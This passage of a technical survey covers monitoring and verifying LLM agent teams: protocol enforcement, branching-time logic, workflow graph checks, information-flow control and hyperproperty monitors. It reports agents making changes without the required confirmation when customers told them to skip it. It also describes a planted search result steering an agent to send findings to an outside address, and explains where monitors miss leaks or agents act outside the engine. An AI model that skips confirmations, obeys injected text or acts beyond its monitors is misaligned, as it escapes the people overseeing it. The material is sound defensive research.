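*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) instead offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows at each point. The experiment used the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, but the simulated customers first told the agent to act without asking for confirmation. The standard agent made changes without the required "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1.

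The Concordat agent committed no violations, but this follows from the design, because the software that released the tools and the script that counted violations both checked for the same words. A customer who answered "yes, but not that one" would also have released the tools. Task success is the more informative result, and it changed little, from 112 to 105 of 128 runs with Haiku and from 20 to 22 of 50 with GPT-4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant. Concordat covers one agent and its user, and Sikaroudi leaves protocols for several agents to future work.

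### Checking messages to outside agents

The team's outside agent may belong to another company that doesn't use ZipperGen or Concordat. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks and messages. It specifies the message format and the stages of a task, but it doesn't require negotiations between agents to be fair or efficient.

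*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds rules for the negotiation itself. The rules require each message to be an offer, counter-offer, acceptance, rejection or disclosure, and they set whose turn it is and when the exchange ends. A program checks each message, and repairs it if necessary, before the other agent receives it.

With 30 trials per condition, both models reached agreement every time under the structured protocol. Without it they succeeded in about 97% and 93% of trials, a difference of only one or two trials per model. Checking the messages also made the outcomes less variable. In an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy, one model bid its true valuation in every trial and the other in only 3.3%, although both models' auctions always allocated the item efficiently. A third task, dividing goods among three parties, succeeded in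 only 4.2% of trials. A message check can reject a bid that is in the wrong format or out of turn, but it can miss a dishonest bid because that bid can look the same as an honest one.

### Conditions on the whole team

Some conditions concern several agents at the same moment. Suppose the TestRunner and the Security agent must never use a test server simultaneously. Each logs its start and stop, but they exchange no messages, so the four events could have occurred in any of six orders. The two periods overlap in four of these. Neither agent can rule out an overlap from its own causal past, and even a central monitor with both logs can establish only that an overlap was possible.

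Francalanza and colleagues describe detecting global predicates as hard in general because a program has to store and go through all possible interleavings of the agents' events. Two agents that each produce ten events and exchange no messages have 184,756 possible interleavings. Efficient methods exist only for restricted kinds of predicate, and most techniques still send all events to one place.

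A team can avoid the search by exchanging more messages. If the two agents pass a single permission back and forth, one agent's use of the server always precedes the other's in the causal order, and each can check this before starting. In *Monitoring Distributed Systems using Knowledge*, Graf, Peled and Quinton use model checking before the run to find out what each process can know, in a logical sense covered later. They then control the system so that at least one process knows of any violation and can report it.

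Other rules are about groups. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) treats a simulation run as a trace of the whole population, containing a trace for each group and individual. A group can have properties that no member has, such as the number of infected agents in it. After each step, the monitor computes what must still happen for the rule to hold, and whether that applies to each member separately or to the group as a whole.

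The order of the operators can change the verdict. In simplified notation, ForAll(F idle) is true if each agent is idle at some point, while F ForAll(idle) is true only if all agents are idle at the same point. If two agents take turns working so that one is always busy, the first formula is true and the second is false. A manager who wants to know when it is safe to shut the team down needs the second.

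Simulated agents advance in common time steps, so the population as a whole has a state at every step. For the code-review team, the first formula depends only on what each agent did, so a monitor can combine the agents' separate reports in any order. The second depends on the relative timing of different agents' events, so the reports may not be enough to determine whether it is true, even after the run has ended.

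## Possible futures in a process graph

Requirement E is that the workflow can still reach an exit from every step. A run that ends properly is weak evidence for this, because it may have passed a branch that would have left it stuck forever. E is a branching-time property, which means that whether it holds depends on the possible continuations at each state, including those the run did not take.

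### Path quantifiers

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981 for properties of this kind. Each temporal operator in CTL has a path quantifier in front of it, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). These letters have nothing to do with the labels of requirements A and E. In CTL, requirement E becomes

AG EF exit

In words: on all paths, always, some path reaches an exit.

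Two other formulas are easy to confuse with this one. The table compares them on two small workflows, assuming that a run stays at an exit once it reaches one. In the first workflow, a reviewer may send a patch back any number of times but can also approve it. In the second, two agents pass a patch back and forth with no path to an exit.

| Formula | Meaning | Reviewer may refuse forever | Agents have no way out |
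|---|---|---|---|
| AF exit | Every path reaches an exit | false | false |
| AG EF exit | An exit always stays reachable | true | false |
| AG EX true | There is always a next step | true | true |

The first formula is too strict for most teams with a human reviewer, because nobody can promise that the reviewer will ever be satisfied. The last formula rules out deadlock but not endless loops. E is between the two in strictness.

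LTL cannot express E. An LTL formula holds for a graph if it holds on every run of the graph. If we delete the approval step from the workflow with the reviewer, every remaining run was already a run of the original. Any LTL formula that held before the deletion therefore still holds, whereas E held before and now fails.

### One run, two graphs

The same pair of workflows shows why no monitor can decide E from one run. Suppose the monitor has seen three refusals in a row. Both workflows can produce this trace, so the monitor must give the same verdict for both. *Satisfied* would be wrong for the workflow without approval, and *violated* would be wrong for the one with approval.

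Waiting does not help a monitor tell the two workflows apart, because even an infinite run of refusals fits both. This differs from requirement C, which was undecidable for a monitor because the run might always continue. Anyone who could see the whole infinite run would know whether it satisfied C.

A run that reaches an exit does not show that the workflow satisfies E either. If the reviewer had a third option that sent the patch to a queue nobody reads, the workflow would violate E, but a run with one refusal and then an approval would look the same. For any trace, one graph can produce it with an exit reachable at every step, and a second graph can produce the same trace but also contain a dead end that the run avoided.

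If the monitor has the graph, it can follow the run and look up whether an exit is reachable from the current node. If E fails only in one part of the graph, the monitor can raise an alarm when the run enters that part. But the monitor uses the run only to find the current node, and a model checker could have computed from the graph in advance whether each node can reach an exit.

The verdict therefore depends on how accurate the graph is. A run can reveal a missing edge by taking a step that the graph does not allow, but a surplus edge goes undetected because a run that never takes it looks the same whether or not the real system allows that step. If one action can lead to several states, the monitor may only be able to narrow the current state to a set of candidates, with an exit reachable from some but not others.

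### Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion

To find out which branching-time properties a monitor *can* handle, researchers use a more general language, Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion. As Aceto and colleagues note in *Adventures in Monitorability*, both LTL and CTL can be embedded in it. Its formulas describe the moves available in a labelled transition system:

- ⟨a⟩φ: some move with action *a* leads to a state where φ holds.
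- [a]φ: every move with action *a* leads to a state where φ holds.
- tt and ff: always true and always false.

The formula [a]ff means that action *a* is impossible in the current state, since no state satisfies ff. A recursive formula that begins with max X may refer back to itself forever, which suits properties that must always hold, while one that begins with min X must stop after finitely many rounds, which suits properties that must eventually hold.

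With *other* standing for any action except *exit*, requirement E is

max Y.( min X.(⟨exit⟩tt ∨ ⟨other⟩X) ∧ [other]Y )

The inner part, which begins with min X, means that the system can exit now or after some sequence of other moves. The outer part requires this to be true now and after every sequence of other moves.

Two fragments of the logic suit monitors.

| Fragment | Operators allowed | What a monitor can detect |
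|---|---|---|
| sHML | tt, ff, ∧, [a], max | violations |
| cHML | tt, ff, ∨, ⟨a⟩, min | satisfactions |

An example from sHML forbids a second proposal before the Committer has decided on the first:

max X.[propose]([decide]X ∧ [propose]ff)

A program can turn this formula into a monitor piece by piece. Each [a] becomes a step in which the monitor reads *a*, each ∧ becomes a choice between continuations, max X becomes a loop, and ff becomes the verdict *violated*. The resulting monitor waits for a proposal and then reads the next action. It returns to the start if that action is a decision and reports a violation if it is another proposal.

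The inner part of E, min X.(⟨exit⟩tt ∨ ⟨other⟩X), belongs to cHML. A monitor that observes a run reaching an exit can correctly report that an exit was reachable from the start. But the outer part uses max and [other], which are not in cHML, so the whole formula is in neither fragment.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2016) state in *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* that every sHML formula has a monitor that can reject a system if and only if the system violates the formula. "Can reject" means that at least one possible run leads to a rejection, so a system with a fault on a rare branch may run for years before its monitor reports anything.

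They also report a theorem by Adrian Francalanza, Luca Aceto and Anna Ingólfsdóttir that the two fragments together are maximal. If a monitor can detect all violations or all satisfactions of a property in the full logic, some formula in one of the fragments expresses that property. Rewriting E would therefore not make it monitorable.

Monitors built in this way may have several moves for one event, which slows them down because a program has to track every option. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues prove that every such monitor has an equivalent with at most one move per event, although its size may be doubly exponential in that of the original.

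### Suppressing actions

A monitor that detects a violation just before it happens may be able to prevent it. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) studies monitors that can hide a system's actions from its surroundings but cannot insert or replace any. Enforcement must be sound and transparent, as with edit automata, but transparency is stricter because a system that already satisfies the formula must keep the same choices at every state, not just the same runs.

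They prove that suppression monitors can enforce every formula in sHML. For the rule about proposals, the monitor lets the first proposal through and hides any further ones until the Committer decides. If a formula is translated directly and two of its parts begin with the same action, the monitor may follow the part that contains no prohibition and let a violation through. The procedure therefore first rewrites the formula so that at most one part applies to any action.

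Outside the fragment, suppression can fail even for very simple rules. An example from the paper, carried over to the code-review team, is the rule that an agent must lack either the power to approve or the power to merge:

[approve]ff ∨ [merge]ff

An agent that can only approve satisfies the rule, so the monitor must allow its approval. For the same reason, the monitor must allow a merge by an agent that can only merge. The monitor observes what an agent does, not what it could have done, so it can't distinguish these agents from one that can do either. That agent therefore keeps both powers, and the monitor fails to enforce the rule. Removing one of the tools before the run fixes this.

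Suppression can't enforce Requirement E either. Hiding actions cannot create an exit that the system lacks. In this model, a system also moves to its next state when the monitor hides its action, so hiding an action that leads to a state with no exit doesn't keep the workflow out of that state.

### Checking requirement E on a graph

To check E on a workflow graph, a program searches forwards from the entry to find every node that a run can reach, then backwards from the exits to find every node that has a path to an exit. E holds if every node in the first set is also in the second. Each search visits each node and edge at most once, so the check takes time linear in the size of the graph.

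Suppose a developer draws this workflow for the code-review team, where a bar separates alternatives:

```
start   → test → router
router  → review | merge | repair
review  → approve | repair
approve → merge → exit
repair  → retest → repair
```

Small patches go from the router straight to the merge. The forward search finds all nine nodes. The backward search starts at *exit* and finds *merge*, then *approve* and *router*, then *review*, *test* and *start*. It never finds *repair* or *retest*, so a patch that goes to repair will circle between them forever. An edge from *retest* back to *test* fixes the fault.

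Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, runs this check together with five others.

| Check | Condition | Result for the graph above |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry has a path to every exit | passes |
| Reverse reachability (requirement E) | Every reachable node has a path to an exit | fails at *repair* and *retest* |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | passes |
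| Router shape | All edges leaving a router are conditional | passes |
| Human gate | The graph contains a human node | passes |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools | passes |

Only the second check finds the loop, because each node in the loop has an outgoing edge. The human gate check passes even though small patches skip the reviewer. An optional, stricter version removes all human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. Here the path *start, test, router, merge* remains, and Agentproof would print it as a witness.

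To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton and searches through pairs of a node and the automaton's state when the run arrives there. For requirement A, the search uses the three-state automaton built earlier and begins with the pair (start, waiting). It reaches *merge* in the state *approved* through the reviewer and in the state *violated* directly from the router. The second pair shows that the graph can violate requirement A, and the path to that pair is the counterexample. There are at most 9 × 3 = 27 pairs, so the search stays fast.

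This search can also find faults that the strict human gate check misses. Suppose the developer deletes the shortcut from the router but adds an edge from *review* to *merge*, for cases where the reviewer does not answer in time. Every path to the merge now passes through a human node, but one of them contains no approval.

### Extracting the graph

Xavier and colleagues' main contribution is the extraction, since the graph algorithms are standard. A developer could verify the same workflows with a general model checker such as SPIN, but would first have to describe each one in SPIN's language. That description took about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes.

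Each of the four frameworks represents workflows differently, so each needs its own extractor. The Google ADK extractor has to flatten nested agents into a single graph, and the AutoGen extractor has to add an entry and an exit.

Some of these steps involve guesswork. In LangGraph, the extractor recognizes a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would classify a human review step called `approval_desk` as a language model, and Agentproof would report a missing gate. It might also mistake a language model step called `human_readable_summary` for a human gate, which is worse. In AutoGen, the extractor connects every speaker without a successor to the exit, so a forgotten handover can look like a proper ending.

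Apart from the problem with human nodes, the extractors found every node and edge in 27 test cases. These cases were short stand-ins for framework code, so we cannot infer from them how well the extractors work on real projects.

### Eighteen workflows and fifteen policies

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, and Agentproof found them all. Two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a badly formed router, and one had a tool node without tools. The unreachable exit was in a brainstorming workflow in which the agents took turns forever. Ten workflows had no human gate, though the annotators thought a gate was arguably unnecessary in some of them.

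They also wrote 15 policies, such as a ban on dropping database tables and a rule that personal data must become anonymous within three steps of retrieval. All 15 fit the tool's seven rule forms. The search through pairs found every forbidden tool call and every breach of a follow-up rule that appeared in 180 random traces. It also found a missing review that the traces did not reach. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

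The defect rates don't measure how often real workflows are faulty, because the researchers inserted the defects to test the tool, as they acknowledge. The 15 policies are weak evidence that seven forms are enough, because the same people designed the forms, wrote the policies and made sure that every form appeared. Requirement A is awkward to express in the seven forms because none of them can refer to earlier events. A developer would have to tag every event other than a merge and require that tag until an approval occurs.

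One of the forms, the deployment approval policy `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is also weaker than it looks. Its automaton waits after a deployment and reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before any approval. A workflow therefore passes if it deploys once and never asks for approval, or if it asks for approval after the deployment, which is the order that requirement A forbids.

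### Parallel branches

The search for requirement E treats a run as being at one node at a time. In the code-review team, the TestRunner and the Security agent work at the same time, and the Committer waits for both. Suppose a developer accidentally puts a router before them, so that only one receives the patch. The Committer then waits forever for the second report, but Agentproof's check passes because every node still has a path to the exit.

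Business process modelling has dealt with this problem for decades. In BPMN, the standard notation for business workflows, tokens mark where a process is. A parallel gateway takes one token from each incoming connection and puts one on each outgoing connection, while an exclusive gateway passes a token along only one of its outgoing connections. In the faulty workflow, the router produces one token, but the Committer's gateway needs two.

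The standard check for such faults is *soundness*, which requires that every case can complete and that no step is dead. The first condition is requirement E applied to arrangements of tokens instead of single nodes. A second check, *safeness*, requires that no connection ever carries more than one token. It catches the opposite mistake, in which a workflow starts two branches in parallel but lets each trigger the next step separately, so the Committer merges the patch twice.

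Kräuter, Rutle and colleagues (2023), in *A Higher-Order Transformation Approach to the Formalization and Analysis of BPMN*, turn a BPMN model into rules for moving tokens, which a model checker can explore. They do this because the BPMN standard describes execution only informally, and readers interpret it differently. In their version, a message disappears if the recipient is not ready for it. A Committer that starts listening just after the test report is sent would therefore miss it, while in a system with message queues it would still receive it. Whoever checks requirement E on a team needs to know whether the real software drops such messages or queues them.

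### Repairing protocols with counterexamples

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker while a language model is still designing a team of agents. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, the resources they must lock before use, and the channels on which they may send messages. It then writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates into the specification language TLA+. Where an agent could decide either way, the program contains both branches.

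The model checker TLC explores every order of events and every branch, up to a limit on the number of waiting messages. If it finds a deadlock, an unreleased lock, or an unread message, the language model receives the sequence of steps that led to the problem and revises the program. In one typical fault, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent, which had to retry a failed step, sent one more message and waited indefinitely for an answer.

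Of 48 tasks, 30 passed on the first attempt and the rest passed after one to four repairs. The largest model had 7.7 million states, and no check took more than a minute.

TraceFix then puts each agent's verified program into that agent's prompt. During the run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that is not in the design. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, using GPT-5-mini for all agents and running 432 simulations of each arrangement.

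| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Program in the prompt, monitor checks against the design | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Program in the prompt, no such check | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents talk in a shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed, so many of its runs stalled on their last objectives. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 points under the monitor and the mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. The agents in the second row also had prompts derived from the verified protocol, so this difference is better evidence for enforcement during the run than for the protocol itself, which the paper's abstract credits with the resilience.

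A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that verification helps. Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed TLC with earlier versions that had failed, on 15 tasks and with the monitor in place throughout. The share of runs with deadlocks or livelocks fell from 31.1% to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

They did not fall to zero because the monitor, unlike TLC, does not check the order of steps, and an agent may ignore the order in its prompt. The perfect final pass rate also calls for some caution, since the loop revises the model until it passes the checker. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified the retries in the model, so the verified model no longer covered everything the task required. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the tool.

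TraceFix does not check requirement E. It looks for deadlocks, and two agents that exchange messages forever are not in deadlock. Xia and colleagues chose not to check that every run ends (AF exit), because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. This justifies omitting AF exit, but AG EF exit would accept such a reviewer as long as approval remained possible. Like LTL formulas, TLA+ formulas describe single runs, so they cannot state AG EF exit directly. A backward search through the states TLC has already explored could still check it.

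### Gates between humans and agents

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) propose a language for software teams made up of people and agents. The developer declares *modes* of work instead of drawing a graph of steps. Each mode, such as producing or reviewing, has its own set of tools. The developer also declares *validators*, which judge a task, and a policy for when they disagree. An engine carries out a task only if the validators' approval has produced a signed token for it.

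If a validator finds a fault that an agent could repair, the engine allows a limited number of attempts. If these fail, or if only a person can resolve the fault, the engine halts until a human acts. Neither route lets a blocked task proceed. Requirement E therefore holds only if someone responds. If nobody reads the notifications, a halted task makes no more progress than one in an endless loop.

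Prifti and colleagues prove that in every run of a well-formed protocol, agents cannot forge tokens, use tools from another mode or override a blocking verdict, and the engine logs every operation. The theorem depends on three assumptions: only validators can sign tokens, agents can reach only the tools of the current mode, and every operation goes through the engine. The guarantees follow mostly from these assumptions. The theorem does not cover an agent that finds a way to run commands outside the engine.

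No two modes may share a tool. This restriction handles the rule that the suppression monitor could not. If approving and merging belong to different modes, no agent has both powers at the same time, and the engine does not have to infer what an agent might have done. Changing modes requires a human to act outside the engine.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents that received the method as written instructions did no better than with a bare prompt. When the engine executed the same method, their solve rate was 14 to 22 percentage points higher, in tests with two strengths of model and up to 191 tasks. There was no gain with a weak model that solved about 15% of the bugs.

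These results support running a process in software rather than describing it in a prompt, but they don't test the human gates. Prifti and colleagues point out that a benchmark without people counts every halt as a failure, so a gate that stops a dangerous change can only lower the score. Their estimate that enforcement reduces failures about fivefold comes from a formula with illustrative values, and the formula assumes that nobody catches any defects without enforcement.

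### What the graph leaves out

A workflow graph represents a step that calls a language model as a single node, but within that step the model may interpret the task in many ways, return an unusable answer or, if the framework allows it, call several tools before the run moves on. The graph does not show whether a repair step ever produces a working patch.

The edges can also cause errors, and the direction of the error depends on the property. For a rule about all paths, such as requirement A, extra edges can cause false alarms but not missed violations. If no path in the graph breaks the rule, no real run that follows the graph does either. Xavier and colleagues rely on this when they call their search sound, but they have not measured how many false alarms it causes.

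Extra edges have the opposite effect on requirement E. Because E only needs some path to exist, an extra edge can make it pass when it should fail. Suppose the router sends a patch to the human reviewer after five failed repairs, but each repair resets the counter to zero. E passes because the graph contains an edge to the reviewer, yet no run will ever take that edge. An exit that depends on a language model's choice has a similar weakness, since the model may never choose it. A plain graph contains no probabilities, so it can't show how likely that choice is. Where the exit matters, a developer can use ordinary code to count the attempts and force the run onto the exit edge.

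E is also easy to satisfy in an unhelpful way. If every node has an edge for giving up, an exit is always reachable, even in a team that never finishes a review, so the manager has to decide which exits count.

Some frameworks allow the graph to change during a run, and adding an agent without a route to an exit can immediately violate E. The check is fast enough to repeat before each change takes effect. It must then search from the run's current position as well as from the entry, because a change may remove the only path from the entry to that position, and a search from the entry alone would miss the part of the graph the run is in.

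## Comparisons between runs: information flow and consistent behaviour

Under requirement F, a confidential finding must not affect what the team sends to an outside agent. Suppose the outside agent maintains a library and the team needs its next version. While checking a patch, the Security agent may discover a vulnerability in the team's own program that is not yet public. Two runs of the team might leave these traces:

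1. {patch}{finding}{ask_today}
2. {patch}∅{ask_friday}

In run 1 the Security agent reports a finding, and the Orchestrator asks for the new version today. In run 2 there is no finding, and the Orchestrator asks for the new version by Friday. The patch is the same in both runs. Neither message mentions a vulnerability, so someone who read only one of the logs would see nothing wrong. But if the team always behaves like this, an outside agent that knows its habits can infer from the word "today" that the team has found something.

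### Non-interference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the general form of this rule, *non-interference*, in 1982. It divides a system's inputs and outputs into public and confidential, and requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Runs 1 and 2 violate it.

A property of single traces holds for a system if it allows each of the system's traces, so one that allows both run 1 and run 2 must accept a team that can produce both. Non-interference is not such a property, because F must accept a team that always asks for today and a team that always asks for Friday, but reject a team that switches between them according to the finding. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called rules of this kind *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those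 sets. F is also a *2-safety* property, because two finite traces are always enough to show a violation.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a single agent run always agrees with itself, so it can't on its own violate a rule that requires consistent behaviour across runs. A monitor that reads one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag any violation of that rule, however capable the model behind it.

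F may be stricter than the manager needs. Perhaps the team may reveal that an update is urgent, but not why. Pandey and colleagues allow for such exceptions with a function D, which extracts the part of the confidential data that the agent may reveal, and a function α, which picks out the parts of a message that matter. For any two runs t and t′, the rule is

low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

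where low is the public input, hi the confidential input and obs what the agent discloses. If D reveals the urgency, runs 1 and 2 no longer conflict, because the urgency differs between them. Two equally urgent findings would still have to produce the same message.

### Requirement F in HyperLTL

HyperLTL, which Clarkson and five colleagues introduced in 2014, adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. Each proposition carries the name of the trace it refers to. F becomes

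∀π ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′)

Here out_π = out_π′ means that the two runs agree, at the current event, on everything the outside agent can read, and in_π ≠ in_π′ means that their public inputs differ. The operator W ("weak until") works like U, except that the right side need never hold if the left side holds forever. The formula therefore requires equal outputs for as long as the public inputs have been equal. Runs 1 and 2 have equal public inputs and outputs at the first two events, but violate the formula at the third.

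Someone has to decide what "everything the outside agent can read" covers. *MNC* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the internal channels of agent systems, such as shared memory and messages between agents, expose information absent from the public output.

The formula also compares the runs event by event. If the Orchestrator spends two extra steps on the finding and then sends the usual message, the messages fall at different positions and the formula is false. This verdict is correct if the outside agent can measure the delay. If it can't, the manager should remove internal events from both traces before comparing them. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) discusses the need to align traces on their public events.

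A second way to write F uses an existential quantifier:

∀π ∃π′. G(¬finding_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′ ∧ out_π = out_π′)

For every run there must be another run with the same public inputs and messages but no finding, so the outside agent can never be sure that a finding exists. Unlike the first version, this version accepts a team that tosses a coin to choose between "today" and "Friday".

### What a monitor can decide about sets of runs

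A monitor for HyperLTL reads a growing collection of runs. A verdict is final if neither longer runs nor additional ones can change it. In 2016 Shreya Agrawal and Borzoo Bonakdarpour extended the definition of monitorability to this setting, identified a syntactic class of monitorable formulas and gave a monitoring algorithm. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues studied how monitorability depends on the way runs reach the monitor.

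For the first version of F, one conflicting pair, such as runs 1 and 2, gives the final verdict *violated*, because no later run can remove the conflict. The verdict can never be *satisfied*, because the next run might conflict with an earlier one. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that *satisfied* is likewise impossible for every formula whose only quantifiers are "for all", unless the formula is trivially true.

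The second version never gets a final verdict if runs can keep arriving. If the monitor has seen run 1 but no matching run without a finding, a match may still come, and even if every run so far has a match, the next may have none. The verdict stays *undecided*, as with requirement C, where each new report reopened the question. Finkbeiner and colleagues conclude that hardly any formula that mixes the two quantifiers is monitorable in this setting. If the manager fixes the number of runs in advance, the monitor can decide at the end, but its verdict covers only the runs it has collected, not others the team could have produced.

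Even the first version is hard to use on ordinary logs. The monitor has to store the outgoing messages for every public input it has seen, and it can compare runs only when an input recurs. A software team, for example, seldom reviews the same patch twice. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) notes that existing methods make assumptions, such as that a run can be restarted or that all runs are available. In practice, engineers either replace F with a stricter rule about single runs or create the second run on purpose.

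### Labels that travel with data

The usual single-run replacement is taint tracking. A program attaches a label to confidential data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and blocks labelled data from leaving. "No labelled value reaches the outside agent" is an ordinary safety property that a monitor can enforce. The payee rule in the replay study also depended on where a value came from, but it had to recognise the value itself. A label stays attached even when the value is paraphrased.

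*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, FIDES, built at Microsoft. A confidentiality label can be the set of users allowed to read the data. When an agent combines two documents, the result gets the intersection of their labels, so text derived from a document readable by {A, B, C} and another readable by {B, C, D} is readable only by {B, C}. A second label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Before a tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy, such as requiring that every recipient of an email be allowed to read its contents.

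Language models make labels spread quickly. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so it is safest to give the answer the combined label of the whole context. Once the Orchestrator has read the finding, even the message "thank you for the release notes" counts as confidential and cannot go to the outside agent.

FIDES limits this by hiding data. If a tool result would change the label of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a second, isolated model answer a question about the contents. If the answer is limited to yes or no, it carries only one bit, so a policy may permit its use.

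Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks. With the checks, the researchers counted no genuine successes for any of the designs they tested. This result depends on good labels, and the researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use. The table shows how the checks affected the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

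| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Labels without hiding lowered the average completion rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding raised it to 50%. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy forbids the payment the user wanted. GPT-4o's mistakes with variables also caused part of the loss, and with the stronger model o1 the advantage of FIDES grew from 8 to 16 points. These experiments hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so they give only a rough idea of how much labels would lower the completion rate under F.

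### Influence through choices and timing

Taint tracking can also be too lenient. Suppose the Orchestrator has two prepared messages, both public, and chooses between them based on the finding. The message it sends contains nothing confidential and has no confidential label, so a label check allows it, even though the choice leaks information about the finding, as in runs 1 and 2. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its choice of action or from delays. Costa and colleagues considered full non-interference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential.

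*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) takes the stricter approach in a small programming language for agents. The language's labels also track the program's control flow, and the paper proves non-interference for every agent written in the language.

Another approach is to test for influence directly. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run. It first looks for text in a tool call that resembles the suspect source. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral content and tests whether the agent would still make the call. In one case, a planted search result told the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent switched to a different tool, and only the replacement test connected that choice to the search result. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared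 with 0.522 for FIDES, but the researchers built the benchmark around the flows that NeuroTaint targets. NeuroTaint also can't stop a leak, because it analyses a run only after it has finished.

Pandey and colleagues found no comparisons between runs in six published protections for agents, including FIDES and CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the data it processes. They judged the designs from their descriptions, without running the software.

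The most dependable way to meet requirement F is to have a separate agent, which receives only public information, write to the outside agent. The content of its messages then cannot depend on the finding, so no monitor has to check it. Pandey and colleagues mention this kind of prevention as an alternative to monitoring, though it requires an extra execution and loses whatever the confidential context would have added to the message. The manager still has to fix when the separate agent writes, for example once per patch, because the finding can influence the timing if the Orchestrator chooses it.

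### Running the same task twice

When the agent has to see the confidential data, a tester can run it twice and change only that data. Pandey and colleagues demonstrate this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other it is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Nine language models judged the steps of these runs, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step, and the ninth did so in three trials, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 trials.

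A model that sees only one run cannot substitute an imagined second run for a real one. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models on whether they could tell if an assistant had given a user someone else's data. The values were interchangeable, so a single run contained no evidence either way, and the best possible accuracy was 50%.

| What the monitoring model received | Accuracy without a comparison rule | Accuracy with a comparison rule |
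|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

The imagined second run contained the right value 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just seen. The models also needed an explicit instruction on what to compare. Several of the models are now old, but a stronger model could not do better with one run, because a single run does not contain the necessary information.

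Choosing what to compare is difficult even for researchers. Pandey and colleagues ran a paired test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant and at first found a statistically significant leak. But the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, and their program had detected a difference in wording. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 episodes, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

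### What randomness changes

So far, a different message in the second run has counted as proof of a leak, but a language model can produce different messages from the same input by chance. Xu notes that batching and numerical effects contribute to this variation, as well as random sampling. If the Orchestrator chooses between "today" and "Friday" at random with equal probability in every run, the outside agent learns nothing about the finding, yet half of all pairs of runs differ.

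The existential version of F accepts this team, but it would also accept one that asks for "today" in 99% of runs with a finding and 1% of runs without. The outside agent could then guess almost perfectly whether there was a finding. A useful rule has to compare probabilities. Given the same public input, each message should be equally likely with and without a finding. *PACE* (2026) uses a tolerant form of this rule as a standard for agent security, under which an observer may tell the two cases apart only up to a small bound δ. It does not claim that its own system meets this standard.

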